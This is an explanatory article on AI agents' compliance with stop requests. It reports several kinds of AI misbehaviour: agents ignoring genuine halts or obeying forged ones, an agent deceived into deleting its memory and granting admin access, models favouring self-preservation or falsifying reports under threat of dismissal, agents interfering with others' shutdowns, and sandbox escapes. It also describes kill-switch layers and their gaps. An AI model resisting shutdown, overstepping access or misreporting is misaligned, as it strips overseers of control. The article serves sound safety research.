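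Failure rates were highest for the plain-text token-budget warning, at 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 failed to stop after 70% of these warnings on Terminal-Bench, but after only 4% of the manager's halts. Non-compliance also rose more clearly during the run than it did with signed requests, from 2% in the first tenth to 10% in the last on SWE-bench, and from 15% to 23% on Terminal-Bench. Each model gave only about 30 replies in each tenth of the run, so the rise is suggestive at best for any single model.

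### Obeying a request that nobody authorised

An agent that stops for anyone may stop when it shouldn't. Perez describes both this failure and the failure to stop when necessary using the emergency button on an escalator, which anyone present may press. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. An unwarranted stop can also injure riders.

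To measure the second kind of failure, Biyani and colleagues hid forged versions of the manager's halt request in material the agent read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as spreadsheets, code files and database results. The right response was to keep working. Each model encountered 32 forged requests, 20 of them in code files. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26, Grok 4.6 for 15, and GPT-5.6 Sol for 12. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each stopped for 5, Fable 5 for 1, and Qwen for none.

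Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check the source of a stop request face a tradeoff between obeying forged requests and ignoring genuine ones. The models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests were the easiest to stop with a forged one. Qwen ignored every forged request but also nearly half of the genuine ones. Only DeepSeek had low rates of both failures.

This conclusion is a little too strong, because it compares the forged manager's halt with genuine requests of all six kinds. The genuine manager's halt was the request that models obeyed most. With that wording alone, in plain text on Terminal-Bench, the results look different:

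| Model | Did not stop for the genuine manager's halt | Stopped for the forged one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 4% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 38% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 81% |

Fable 5 told genuine requests to stop from forged ones almost perfectly, without any signature. Both reached the agent as text, but the genuine requests appeared at the end of the terminal's output and the forged ones inside a file or query result. Fable 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro seem to have used this difference in position. The percentages are rough, since each model received only 50 genuine and 32 forged requests. The result still suggests that training can teach a model much about which text to treat as an order, although a cleverer forgery might imitate the genuine position too.

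How suspicious an agent should be also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that ignoring a genuine stop costs M, obeying a forged one costs W, and the agent thinks a request is genuine with probability p. Stopping is better whenever

pM > (1 − p)W, or p > W/(W + M)

If ignoring a genuine stop request does nine times as much harm as obeying a false one, the agent should stop whenever it thinks the request has more than a 10% chance of being genuine. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. Good checkpoints reduce the harm of stopping wrongly, because the owner can restart a migration and lose only a few minutes. An agent with reliable checkpoints and no running side effects can therefore stop for almost anyone and check afterwards whether the request was genuine, but a payment agent halfway through a transfer can't. An attacker can also resend the same forged request after every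 restart, so the harm from even brief interruptions can add up.

### An agent that accepted a copied name

Forged requests also reached live agents. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira et al. gave six agents email accounts, persistent file storage and unrestricted command-line access, and connected them to a Discord chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks making ordinary requests of the agents and trying to mislead them.

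One agent, Ash, belonged to Chris. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for private information about other users. Ash found this suspicious, refused to cooperate further and told the researcher to ask Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed, and refused.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same copied name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, so it had no record of its suspicions. It accepted the impostor as its owner based on the display name and the tone of the messages, and agreed without resistance to shut down its system. Shapira and colleagues summarise the outcome as compliance with a shutdown, but the exchange they illustrate shows only the preparations for one. The impostor also got Ash to delete the files that held its memory,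 tool settings and records of past conversations, and to hand over administrative access.

This would pass a test that scored only obedience. Stopping on request is valuable because it keeps the owner in control, but here it gave control to a stranger. The deleted files were also the state Ash would have needed to restart, so the damage went beyond the lost run.

The same weakness took other forms. One researcher persuaded Ash to keep its rules in a document that the researcher could edit, then added an occasion on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. Another researcher used Ash's guilt over a real privacy mistake to make it agree to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered whenever someone new addressed it, because it could not halt its own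 processing. Chris then told it to stay, and it stayed. An agent's statement that it has stopped is therefore of little use unless the harness can actually stop it.

Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner of Ash, one of the agents in the study, before one succeeded. Agents also rejected more than 14 variations of fake system commands and invented authority tags. These are case studies, so they show that an agent can obey an impostor but not how often one would.

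### What a signed request settles

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, where it would apply in every channel. This would probably have stopped the impostor, but it works only on services that provide such an ID. A signature is more general because it depends on a secret key rather than on the service.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this request for this task, and that nobody has changed the text since. It doesn't show that the person had the right to use the key. The signature is still valid if a thief copies the key or an employee uses it without permission, so an organisation has to decide who holds keys and how to withdraw one.

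The agent also needs a trustworthy copy of the fingerprint. Ash's impostor rewrote the files that held Ash's instructions, and anyone with that access could replace the owner's fingerprint with their own. A milder risk is that context compaction might leave the fingerprint out of the summary. It is safer for the harness to keep the fingerprint outside the conversation and do the comparison itself.

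An old stop request can also cause trouble if someone resends it. Suppose an operator signs a stop request on Monday and resumes the run on Tuesday. Anyone with a copy of Monday's request could send it again, and its signature would still match the text and the task. Biyani and colleagues include the time in the signed content, but the check they describe covers only the signature, the task and the text. A real system would also have to reject requests that are too old or that it has already carried out.

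The experiments also did not show that the signature check protects agents from forgeries. All the requests in the signed trials were genuine, as every check that the harness accepted on the benchmarks confirmed, and forged requests appeared only in runs without the check. Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably stop for fewer forgeries if it could check them, but it stopped without being able to check in 26 of 32 cases, and an agent like GPT-5.6 Sol that rarely checks might not use the tool. The obvious next experiment is to mix genuine and forged requests and give the agent the check for both.

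If an agent obeyed only signed stop requests, a colleague without a key who saw it deleting the wrong files could not stop it by telling it to. The agent could instead pause when it receives an unsigned request and ask its operator to confirm. This causes little delay when someone is available to answer, but during an overnight run a stranger could hold up the agent until morning.

### Whether the tests look like tests

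A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and possibly better, than it would in ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues measured how recognisable their trials were by showing transcripts to two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each judge answered five versions of a question about whether the conversation was a test or real use, with a number from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly a test).

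| Source of the recording | Average score before the stop request | Average score with the request and the reply |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Developer sessions | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The judges recognised the benchmark runs as tests with or without a stop request. The developer sessions looked more like real use, but a stop request made the judges much more likely to suspect a test. Biyani and colleagues also gave the same judges a separate collection of labelled transcripts, in which real conversations averaged 0.81 and tests 0.97. The judges therefore lean towards calling everything a test, and the interrupted developer sessions, at 0.79, scored about the same as real conversations.

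Developer sessions interrupted late scored lower (0.74) than those interrupted early (0.85), perhaps because the judges had seen more ordinary work by then. Scores also varied with the wording of the request, averaging 0.70 for a scheduled shutdown and 0.89 for a production incident. The most dramatic request was the easiest to recognise, though the transcripts differed in other ways.

These scores reflect the impressions of outside judges who also saw the agent's reply, so they don't establish what the tested model recognised or whether it acted on this. If models generally behaved better when they recognised a test, the developer sessions should have produced the most non-compliance, but their rate was higher than on SWE-bench and lower than on Terminal-Bench. That comparison is weak evidence either way because the three sets also used different interfaces and scoring rules. Still, the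 high scores make a low failure rate on the benchmarks less reassuring than the same rate in the developer sessions.

### Stopping an agent on a live server

The agent's commands never run when a recording is replayed, so a reply that accepts the stop doesn't show that the agent's processes ended or that its access closed. The trials also don't test whether an agent would try to prevent a stop request. All the tasks were software work, and an agent that handles purchases or laboratory equipment might respond differently.

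In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested agents that ran real commands on a live server. Each agent's task was a routine health check, which meant reading the disk use, memory, load and busiest programs and then writing a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a halt that told it to issue no further commands and report what it had done. The halt arrived either at the end of a command's output or as a separate message in the conversation.

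GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models, did not stop in any of 40 trials. After the halt instruction, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. When the instruction came at the end of the output, none of 20 agents mentioned it. When it came as a separate message, all 20 acknowledged it in their final reports but still finished the job.

On the same server, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, even though the halt came in the output, while GPT-4o mini again stopped in none. In a further test with simulated tools, six models stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28. None of the other five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, stopped in more than 5 of 20 trials.

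These failure rates are far higher than those in ShutdownMod. Several of the models are older, and nobody had told them in advance what a halt would look like. Another test by Biyani and colleagues suggests that failure rates also depend heavily on the model. They sent each of 19 models a plain direct stop, once in each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, failed to stop in 78% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 44%, while Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and several others always stopped. Sonnet 5 did badly in both studies. The rates for individual models are imprecise, since DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 18% of direct-stop trials in one set of 50 and in 8% in the other.

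Obeying an instruction not to start is different from stopping partway, and an operator can't infer one behaviour from the other. Munirathinam set up the server to show arriving agents a notice barring automated access. GPT-4o mini obeyed the notice in all 20 trials, although it never stopped once it was working. Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed it in 11 of 20, but stopped midway in a larger share of trials.

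When GPT-4o's instructions said that the owner had authorised the check, it went ahead despite the notice in 4 of 5 trials. Claude Code withdrew in both of its trials, treating the server's notice as more authoritative than the claim in its instructions. Ignoring the notice would be right only if the owner really had given permission, but neither agent could verify the notice or the claim of permission.

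Munirathinam tested one agent at a time, as did Biyani and colleagues. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that drills like the one Tsipursky proposes should also cover agents working as a team. The commentary cites OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. A stop request may reach only some of the agents, and one that receives it may already have handed its unfinished work to one that doesn't.

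## Competing explanations for why some agents do not stop

An agent that keeps working after a genuine stop request may be giving priority to its unfinished task. It may have learned to preserve itself, or it may have misread the request or doubted its source. It may be acting out a role that the situation suggests, or reacting to signs that it is being tested. A transcript that shows only the agent running another command is consistent with any of these explanations.

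The right remedy depends on the explanation. Signed stop requests help an agent that doubts the sender, but not one that puts its task first. Training that rewards stopping could correct a bias towards finishing. If agents resist only when contrived scenarios prompt them to, laboratory tests exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. Thorstad adds that knowing the source and extent of shutdown resistance would help people judge whether preventing it is worth the loss in performance.

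### Predictions that separate the explanations

| Explanation | What should reduce non-compliance | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of the unfinished task | Nobody needs the work any more, or someone else will finish it | Whether the agent itself keeps running, as long as the work gets done |
| Self-preservation | The stop would end a different system | Whether anyone still needs the work |
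| Confusion or doubt | The agent can check the sender and knows how to reply | How much work remains |
| Role-play | An ordinary setting with no character or story to act out | Whether the request is genuine |

Task priority and self-preservation are hard to tell apart in an ordinary run, because stopping the agent also stops its work. In the instrumental argument, an agent protects itself only because it must keep running to achieve its goal. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the agent has no task to finish or when someone cancels the task.

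Recognising a test doesn't fit the table, because it could make an agent either more or less likely to stop. The agent might stop to look well behaved, or it might treat the threat of shutdown as fiction and resist it as part of the story.

### The reasons agents give

Biyani and colleagues sorted the non-compliant replies in their ShutdownMod trials by stated reason. They had another model answer eight yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether the agent said its work was nearly finished, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a single label. The table gives the share of each label among about 170 replies on SWE-bench Verified, 740 on Terminal-Bench 2 and 275 in the developer sessions.

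| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Accepts the stop, but uses the command for postponing | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| No reason stated | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 12.0% | 10.1% | 17.8% |

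The reasons agents gave for not stopping depended on the request. On Terminal-Bench 2, 71% of the non-compliant replies to the production incident request called it suspicious, while 48% of those to the scheduled shutdown request said that the task came first. The developer sessions showed the same contrast, at 41% and 70%. This pattern is plausible because a message about an emergency elsewhere resembles the tricks that agents learn to distrust.

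The reasons agents gave also matched how far along they were in the task. On SWE-bench, no agent said its work was nearly finished during the first 40% of a recording, and about three quarters of the replies that said this came in the last 30%.

Biyani and colleagues caution that a reason can fit the circumstances without being the cause. On the two benchmarks, a few agents said the signature was invalid, although every check the harness accepted had succeeded. The labelling rule recorded "no reason" whenever that label scored at least 0.5 out of 1, even if another label scored higher, so some replies in that row may have hinted at a reason.

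### Doubt and confusion

Doubt is the easiest explanation to test, because an experimenter can give the agent a way to resolve it. Most models stopped more reliably once they received signed requests and instructions for replying, as this explanation predicts.

Doubt about whether a stop request is genuine could explain most of Qwen 3.8 27B's failures to comply, but none of Grok 4.6's. On Terminal-Bench 2, only about 10% of Qwen's non-compliant replies came after it had confirmed that the request was genuine. Grok failed to comply 13 times in 3,000 trials, each time after confirming that the request was genuine, and 11 of those 13 requests were scheduled shutdowns.

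In the developer sessions, some agents accepted the stop but used the wrong command, probably because they were confused about how to reply. It is harder to explain why agents continued silently. In 385 of the 502 non-compliant replies from the runs without signatures, the agent neither stopped nor used the commands for postponing or refusing. An agent might do this because it overlooked the request, dismissed it as a planted message, or preferred to finish its task.

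### The unfinished task

Agents' low rate of disobeying cancellations is the best evidence that they were protecting their tasks. Cancellations and scheduled shutdowns both ordered the agent to terminate immediately, so an agent protecting itself would have had the same reason to resist either one. But on Terminal-Bench 2, models failed to comply with scheduled shutdowns about six times as often as with cancellations.

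The cancellation explained why the work should end, which might have made it more believable, but the labels suggest that this accounts for only part of the difference. Agents called the request suspicious in about 1.4% of scheduled-shutdown trials and 0.3% of cancellation trials. They said that the task came first in about 3% of scheduled-shutdown trials but in fewer than 0.1% of cancellation trials, where nobody wanted the work anymore.

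Similarly, in separate experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs according to Perez, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued in 2025 that conflicting instructions might explain why some agents do not stop. An agent told both to complete its task and to allow shutdown has to decide which instruction takes precedence, and it could choose the task without having any wider goal of its own. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues found models more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for a simple version of the argument. The system prompt normally ranks higher, so a model that settled the conflict by rank should have resisted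 less.

### Self-preservation without an unfinished task

Researchers can test for self-preservation separately by threatening a system that has no work in progress. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another. Each model judged the same 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement.

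Suppose the current system averages 80% across several benchmarks and its replacement averages 81.5%. A model could reasonably recommend switching, or decide that 1.5 points aren't worth the trouble, but its answer shouldn't depend on which system it is playing. Migliarini and colleagues define the self-preservation rate as the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, but recommends switching when it plays the replacement.

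The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. Reversals were most common when the replacement was less than 2 points better. Models playing the current system often cited switching costs or operational risks that the scenario didn't mention, but dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement.

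A tendency to prioritize unfinished tasks can't explain these reversals, but role-play can, because the models weren't the systems in the scenarios and had nothing to lose from the decision. A model that argues for whichever side its instructions assign would produce the same pattern.

Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as an outside evaluator. Models playing the replacement consistently tended to agree with this neutral verdict. The models with the highest rates agreed with it weakly or disagreed when they played the current system. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the reversals come mainly from the current system resisting replacement. But when the gap was small, gpt-oss-20b's neutral verdict usually favoured keeping the current system, so at least some of its reversals probably came from the replacement overselling itself. The neutral role also doesn't rule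 out role-play as an explanation, because it removes both the assigned character and the threat.

Adding a sentence to the instructions changed the rate considerably in two versions of the model Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering:

| Addition to the instructions | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
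| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Telling the version without extended reasoning that the scenario was an evaluation made almost no difference. The reasoning version's rate fell by 13.5 points, which could mean that it recognised what the test was for and answered accordingly. But this is weak evidence, because its rate without that statement had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs.

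The version without extended reasoning still reversed its answer in 32.1% of scenarios when told to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign that self-preservation competes with explicit instructions. The model could also have followed its assigned role more closely than the instruction to accept replacement. The reversal rate dropped sharply when the instructions mentioned the company's interests, which suggests that much of the behaviour depends on what the model takes its job to be.

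In a more realistic version, each model kept its own name and compared real benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. A simple drive to keep running would also lead a model to resist its own successor, so this looks more like loyalty to a product family. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether that loyalty comes from training data or from deliberate tuning.

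Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest reversal rate, but it accepted replacement by nearly any system, including some with weaker published results, so its low rate may reflect deference more than careful weighing of the evidence. Deference is useful when an operator orders a stop, but a deferential model gives poor advice about whether to replace a system.

### Choices under a threat of shutdown

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts models under more direct pressure with SurvivalBench, a benchmark of 1,000 written scenarios. In each, an AI system working in a field such as medicine or finance faces a crisis that could end in its shutdown. The model chooses between a safe option that may lead to its shutdown and a risky one that protects it but may break the law or harm people. It must give two answers, a "superficial thought" that users would see and an "inner thought"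 that nobody else would see.

Across 20 models, hidden answers often favored the risky option much more than visible ones did. GPT-5-Chat chose it in 0.9% of its visible answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones, while Grok 4 chose it in 2.7% and 68.2%. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may conceal a tendency to preserve themselves, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to reveal a model's real thoughts, and they treat their use of the inner thought as exploratory.

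Asking a model for both a public answer and a secret one may itself produce much of the contrast between them, because it invites the model to write a character with something to hide. When Lu and colleagues asked three smaller models for a single answer, risky choices were much rarer than in the hidden answers. Llama 3.1 8B made them in 4.1% of single answers, compared with 45.9% of hidden ones. The rate fell from 25.8% to 8.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 14.0% to 6.3% for a DeepSeek model based on Llama. One larger model, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, showed the opposite contrast, with risky choices in 25.3% of its visible answers and 1.3% of its hidden ones. That result would be surprising if hidden answers generally revealed a wish to survive.

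In Lu and colleagues' tests with the single-answer format, stressing the importance of the model's mission raised the rate of risky choices from 8.2% to 46.4% in Qwen3-8B, from 4.1% to 9.9% in Llama and from 6.3% to 14.1% in the DeepSeek model. Stressing the model's value to society, or the long-term benefits of its choice, had smaller effects. The mission result can't separate the task explanation from the survival explanation, because the sentences about the mission also warned the model that after a shutdown it would become "nothing more than an inactive, useless entity".

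The same three models provide somewhat better evidence of a learned tendency. Lu and colleagues identified a direction in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, that they associated with self-preservation. Pushing the activations along this direction increased risky choices, and pushing them the opposite way reduced such choices. The choices therefore depend on something measurable inside the models, but it could be their representation of a self-preserving character, which they would use when playing one. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the models have a personality of their own.

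In a smaller experiment, four models each managed a company's accounts through five runs of a five-year simulation, with a warning that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. None falsified its report in the two profitable years, but in the last of the three loss-making years, between 40% and 80% of the reports from each model showed a false profit. This comparison shows that losses affected reporting, but it doesn't show that the threat of dismissal did, because the warning applied in every year. Models might also hide losses to please the board. A version with losses and no threat of dismissal would help separate these explanations.

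A 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues placed leading models in a simulated company and found some of the highest rates of misconduct when the models were threatened with replacement. Perez reports that the models acted against the executive responsible for the replacement in 79% to 96% of runs.

### Ordinary settings

If agents resist shutdown mainly because it fits a dramatic story, they should resist less often in ordinary situations. *The Shadow Self* (2026), by Chen and colleagues, tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios without malicious inputs, manipulation or system failures, and compared how often they misbehaved for different motives. According to Perez, the misalignment rate was 15.8% for resisting shutdown, among the lowest of any motive, and 26.0% for minimising effort.

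Perez contrasts the 15.8% with the rates of 79% to 97% in the high-pressure experiments. The drop fits the role-play explanation but doesn't exclude the others, because a benign scenario also gives an agent less reason to protect itself and fewer conflicting instructions to misread. The studies also tested different models and scored them differently, so some of the gap may be unrelated to how dramatic the scenarios were.

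The higher rate for minimising effort is hard to reconcile with a strong general drive to finish tasks, because an agent with that drive would be unlikely to do less work than it should. The two tendencies could still exist in different agents, or in the same agent at different times. For example, a coding agent might skip some tests during a migration and then insist on submitting the result when someone tells it to stop.

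## Stopping an agent from outside the model, and who may order it

An operator can halt an agent without knowing why it ignores stop requests. Since the model can act only through the harness, which is ordinary software, Perez argues that conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop an agent whatever the model produces. These controls have to be out of the agent's reach. A coding agent with administrator rights over the computer that holds its off switch could disable the switch.

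### Where an operator can cut an agent off

An agent needs a harness to run its loop, credentials to use accounts, a model to choose its actions, a network to reach other systems, and hardware to run on. An operator can cut off any of these, but doing so can leave something running.

| Layer | What stops | How fast | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | New tool calls and model requests in that run | Almost at once, or when the current action ends | Commands, sub-agents and scheduled jobs that the agent already started |
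| Credentials | New requests to the accounts they open | At once if the service checks for revocation, otherwise when the current access token expires | Local work, and requests that a service has already accepted |
| Model access | Further decisions by the model | Within 35 seconds in OpenAI's research system | The harness, running commands and scripts the agent wrote earlier |
| Network | Traffic to and from the machine | Almost at once | Work on the machine itself, and jobs queued elsewhere |
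| Hardware | Everything on that machine | At once | Copies and jobs on other machines |

Halting the harness is the most precise option, because it affects a single run, but the effect depends on the exact command. The UK AI Security Institute's *Control Channel* documents the controls in Inspect, its tool for testing AI systems. An operator can cancel a task, drain it or pause it. Draining lets current test runs finish but starts no new ones. An ordinary pause also only prevents new work from starting, unless the operator adds an option to hold the runs already in progress. An operator who forgot that option would leave the test's agents working.

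Revoking credentials is easier if each agent has its own. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving an agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions only for its task. If the migrating agent borrows an engineer's login, revoking that login also locks out the engineer, probably when someone needs the engineer's help. Microsoft's Entra identity service lets administrators disable an agent's identity. But Entra's access tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes, and a service that checks only the expiry time will keep accepting a token after an administrator disables the agent's identity.

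Sherlock also suggests credentials that expire, so that an agent can't run indefinitely if everyone forgets about it. A 12-hour migration with one-hour credentials would need 11 renewals. If a program renews them, the expiry adds little protection, and if a person has to renew them, the run halts when one expires while that person is asleep. A workable compromise is to have someone approve renewals in advance, up to a fixed time.

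At the network layer, CrowdStrike's Falcon security software can isolate a computer from everything except its own management connection. Sherlock proposes routing an agent's traffic through a gateway, where staff can watch for spikes in activity, unusually large downloads or repeated permission denials. The owner of the system an agent is acting on can also shut it out. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, according to Perez, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Shutting an agent out protects only that system, and the agent keeps running until someone who controls another layer stops it.

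Cutting power is the crudest option and depends least on software. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 for building stop mechanisms into AI computing clusters, because software safeguards assume that "you can pull the plug on the hardware". In September 2026, Nvidia launched Sentry, a hardware-level product that, according to IT Brew, monitors agents and quarantines those that go outside their boundaries. Turning off a shared machine also ends everyone else's jobs on it and loses any unsaved work, so it suits cases where the other layers have failed.

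An operator should start with the layer through which the harm is happening. If a payment agent is sending money to the wrong accounts, the operator should revoke its banking credentials first, even if the harness keeps running for another minute. If the migrating agent has misread its instructions, halting the harness is enough and leaves a cleaner record to resume from.

### OpenAI's Control Room

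OpenAI built a system for cutting off model access after a run failed to stop automatically. In September 2026, a research model in training got through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI wrote that the failure had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

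OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can stop any of them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case, a documented argument about the job's risks, and returns a job ID.
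2. Whenever the job needs model output, it sends a request with this ID to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if the answer is yes.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
5. When the job next asks for output, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

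Output stops at most 35 seconds after the order. The lag comes from a cache of permissions, which OpenAI needs because of the number of requests. Presumably an engine can reuse a recent approval for a short time, so a stopped job keeps its old approval until that expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the lag to zero. Even 35 seconds gives an agent time to do something, since the median turn in Claude Code lasts only about 45 seconds.

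Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because many teams write the code for research jobs and change it often, so OpenAI considered that code a poor place for a critical safeguard. The inference layer has a few uniform code paths, and every request for output must go through one of them. A stop therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code, which failed to stop the run in September.

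CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's process may continue after the stop but can't obtain more output through the controlled system. If the migrating agent has written and started a script that converts files one by one, the script would keep running after Control Room stopped the job, because it needs no more model output. Someone would have to end it separately. Control Room also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. It doesn't control models that other companies run either, so network restrictions have to cover cases like the September incident, which involved an outside chatbot. When OpenAI resumed its paused training on October 1, it had cut the models off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

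OpenAI designed Control Room to fail closed, which means that if it breaks, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. If it failed open, jobs would continue without permission, so an attacker or a misbehaving agent could escape control by disabling it. The Insider reports that this design already applied to research on frontier models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days. One outage can therefore halt all of that research at once, though a laboratory can probably tolerate this more easily than a hospital could. OpenAI uses separate tools to take down the models it serves to the public.

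All these figures come from OpenAI. CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

The 35-second lag also starts only when someone orders the stop. Most of the delay in September came earlier, between the alert and the shutdown. OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. A doubtful run could therefore continue for half an hour before Control Room receives an order, and the lag would then be about 2% of the total delay. Letting the monitoring system order the stop avoids this wait but causes more unnecessary stops.

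### Drills that check whether everything stopped

Tsipursky proposes a drill in which someone withdraws an agent's permission partway through a task and checks what stopped. This tests the stop mechanism, not how often models obey. Homeland Security Newswire calls it a "stand-down drill" and recommends that organisations run one before giving an agent access to anything.

One reason to include teams of agents in these drills is that one agent may interfere with another's shutdown. Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models in September 2026, and Financial Express reports that agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents were involved. An explicit instruction not to interfere reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Because these were controlled experiments,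 the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a company's own systems. The results are still a good reason to order the halt through a layer that none of the agents can reach.

A useful drill checks each layer separately, because a stop can work at one layer and fail at another. Besides Tsipursky's checks on credentials, queued actions and delegated tasks, the person running the drill should compare the time of the stop order with the time of the model's last output, and look for files or database records that changed after the halt.

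If 30 independent drills of a halt all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of drills). Showing that a halt fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 drills without a failure. Automation makes that many drills feasible for a harness. It is better to vary the moment of the halt and the type of work than to repeat the same easy case. Any change to the agent's tools or permissions can make earlier results out of date.

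### Who may order a stop

Perez argues that a stop button is only one part of a stop, and that any arrangement has to answer four questions: what can be halted, at what point and how quickly (technical affordances); who may order a halt, and against whose objections (interruption authority); what evidence justifies the order (epistemic triggers); and whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence (epistemic standing). The answers are simple for an escalator, because anyone present may press the button and anyone can see that a person is trapped.

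Different organisations control different layers of an agent. A company using a hosted agent can usually revoke the agent's credentials, but only the developer can take the model offline, and the cloud provider controls the machines. IT Brew asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should decide to stop AI embedded in business software. A contract could settle this by giving each party authority over its own layer and a duty to act when the other asks. Without such a contract, the party that first sees the harm may have to persuade someone else to stop it.

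Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed what happens when the rules for ordering a stop aren't settled beforehand. A US Commerce Department directive had barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government hadn't published the directive or disclosed a specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the weakness behind the directive was narrow and already known, and that no harm had been shown. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute. In Perez's terms, the means of stopping existed, but the authority, the evidence and the standing were all in dispute.

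Authority over releases is often clearer within a developer than authority over running systems. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a four-person safety committee at OpenAI that can halt or delay a new model's release. That power doesn't obviously extend to an agent in the middle of a task. Perez compared several frontier developers' safety frameworks and found none that provided for halting a model already running. Control Room, which OpenAI announced a month after the October version of Perez's comparison, provides a way to do this for research jobs.

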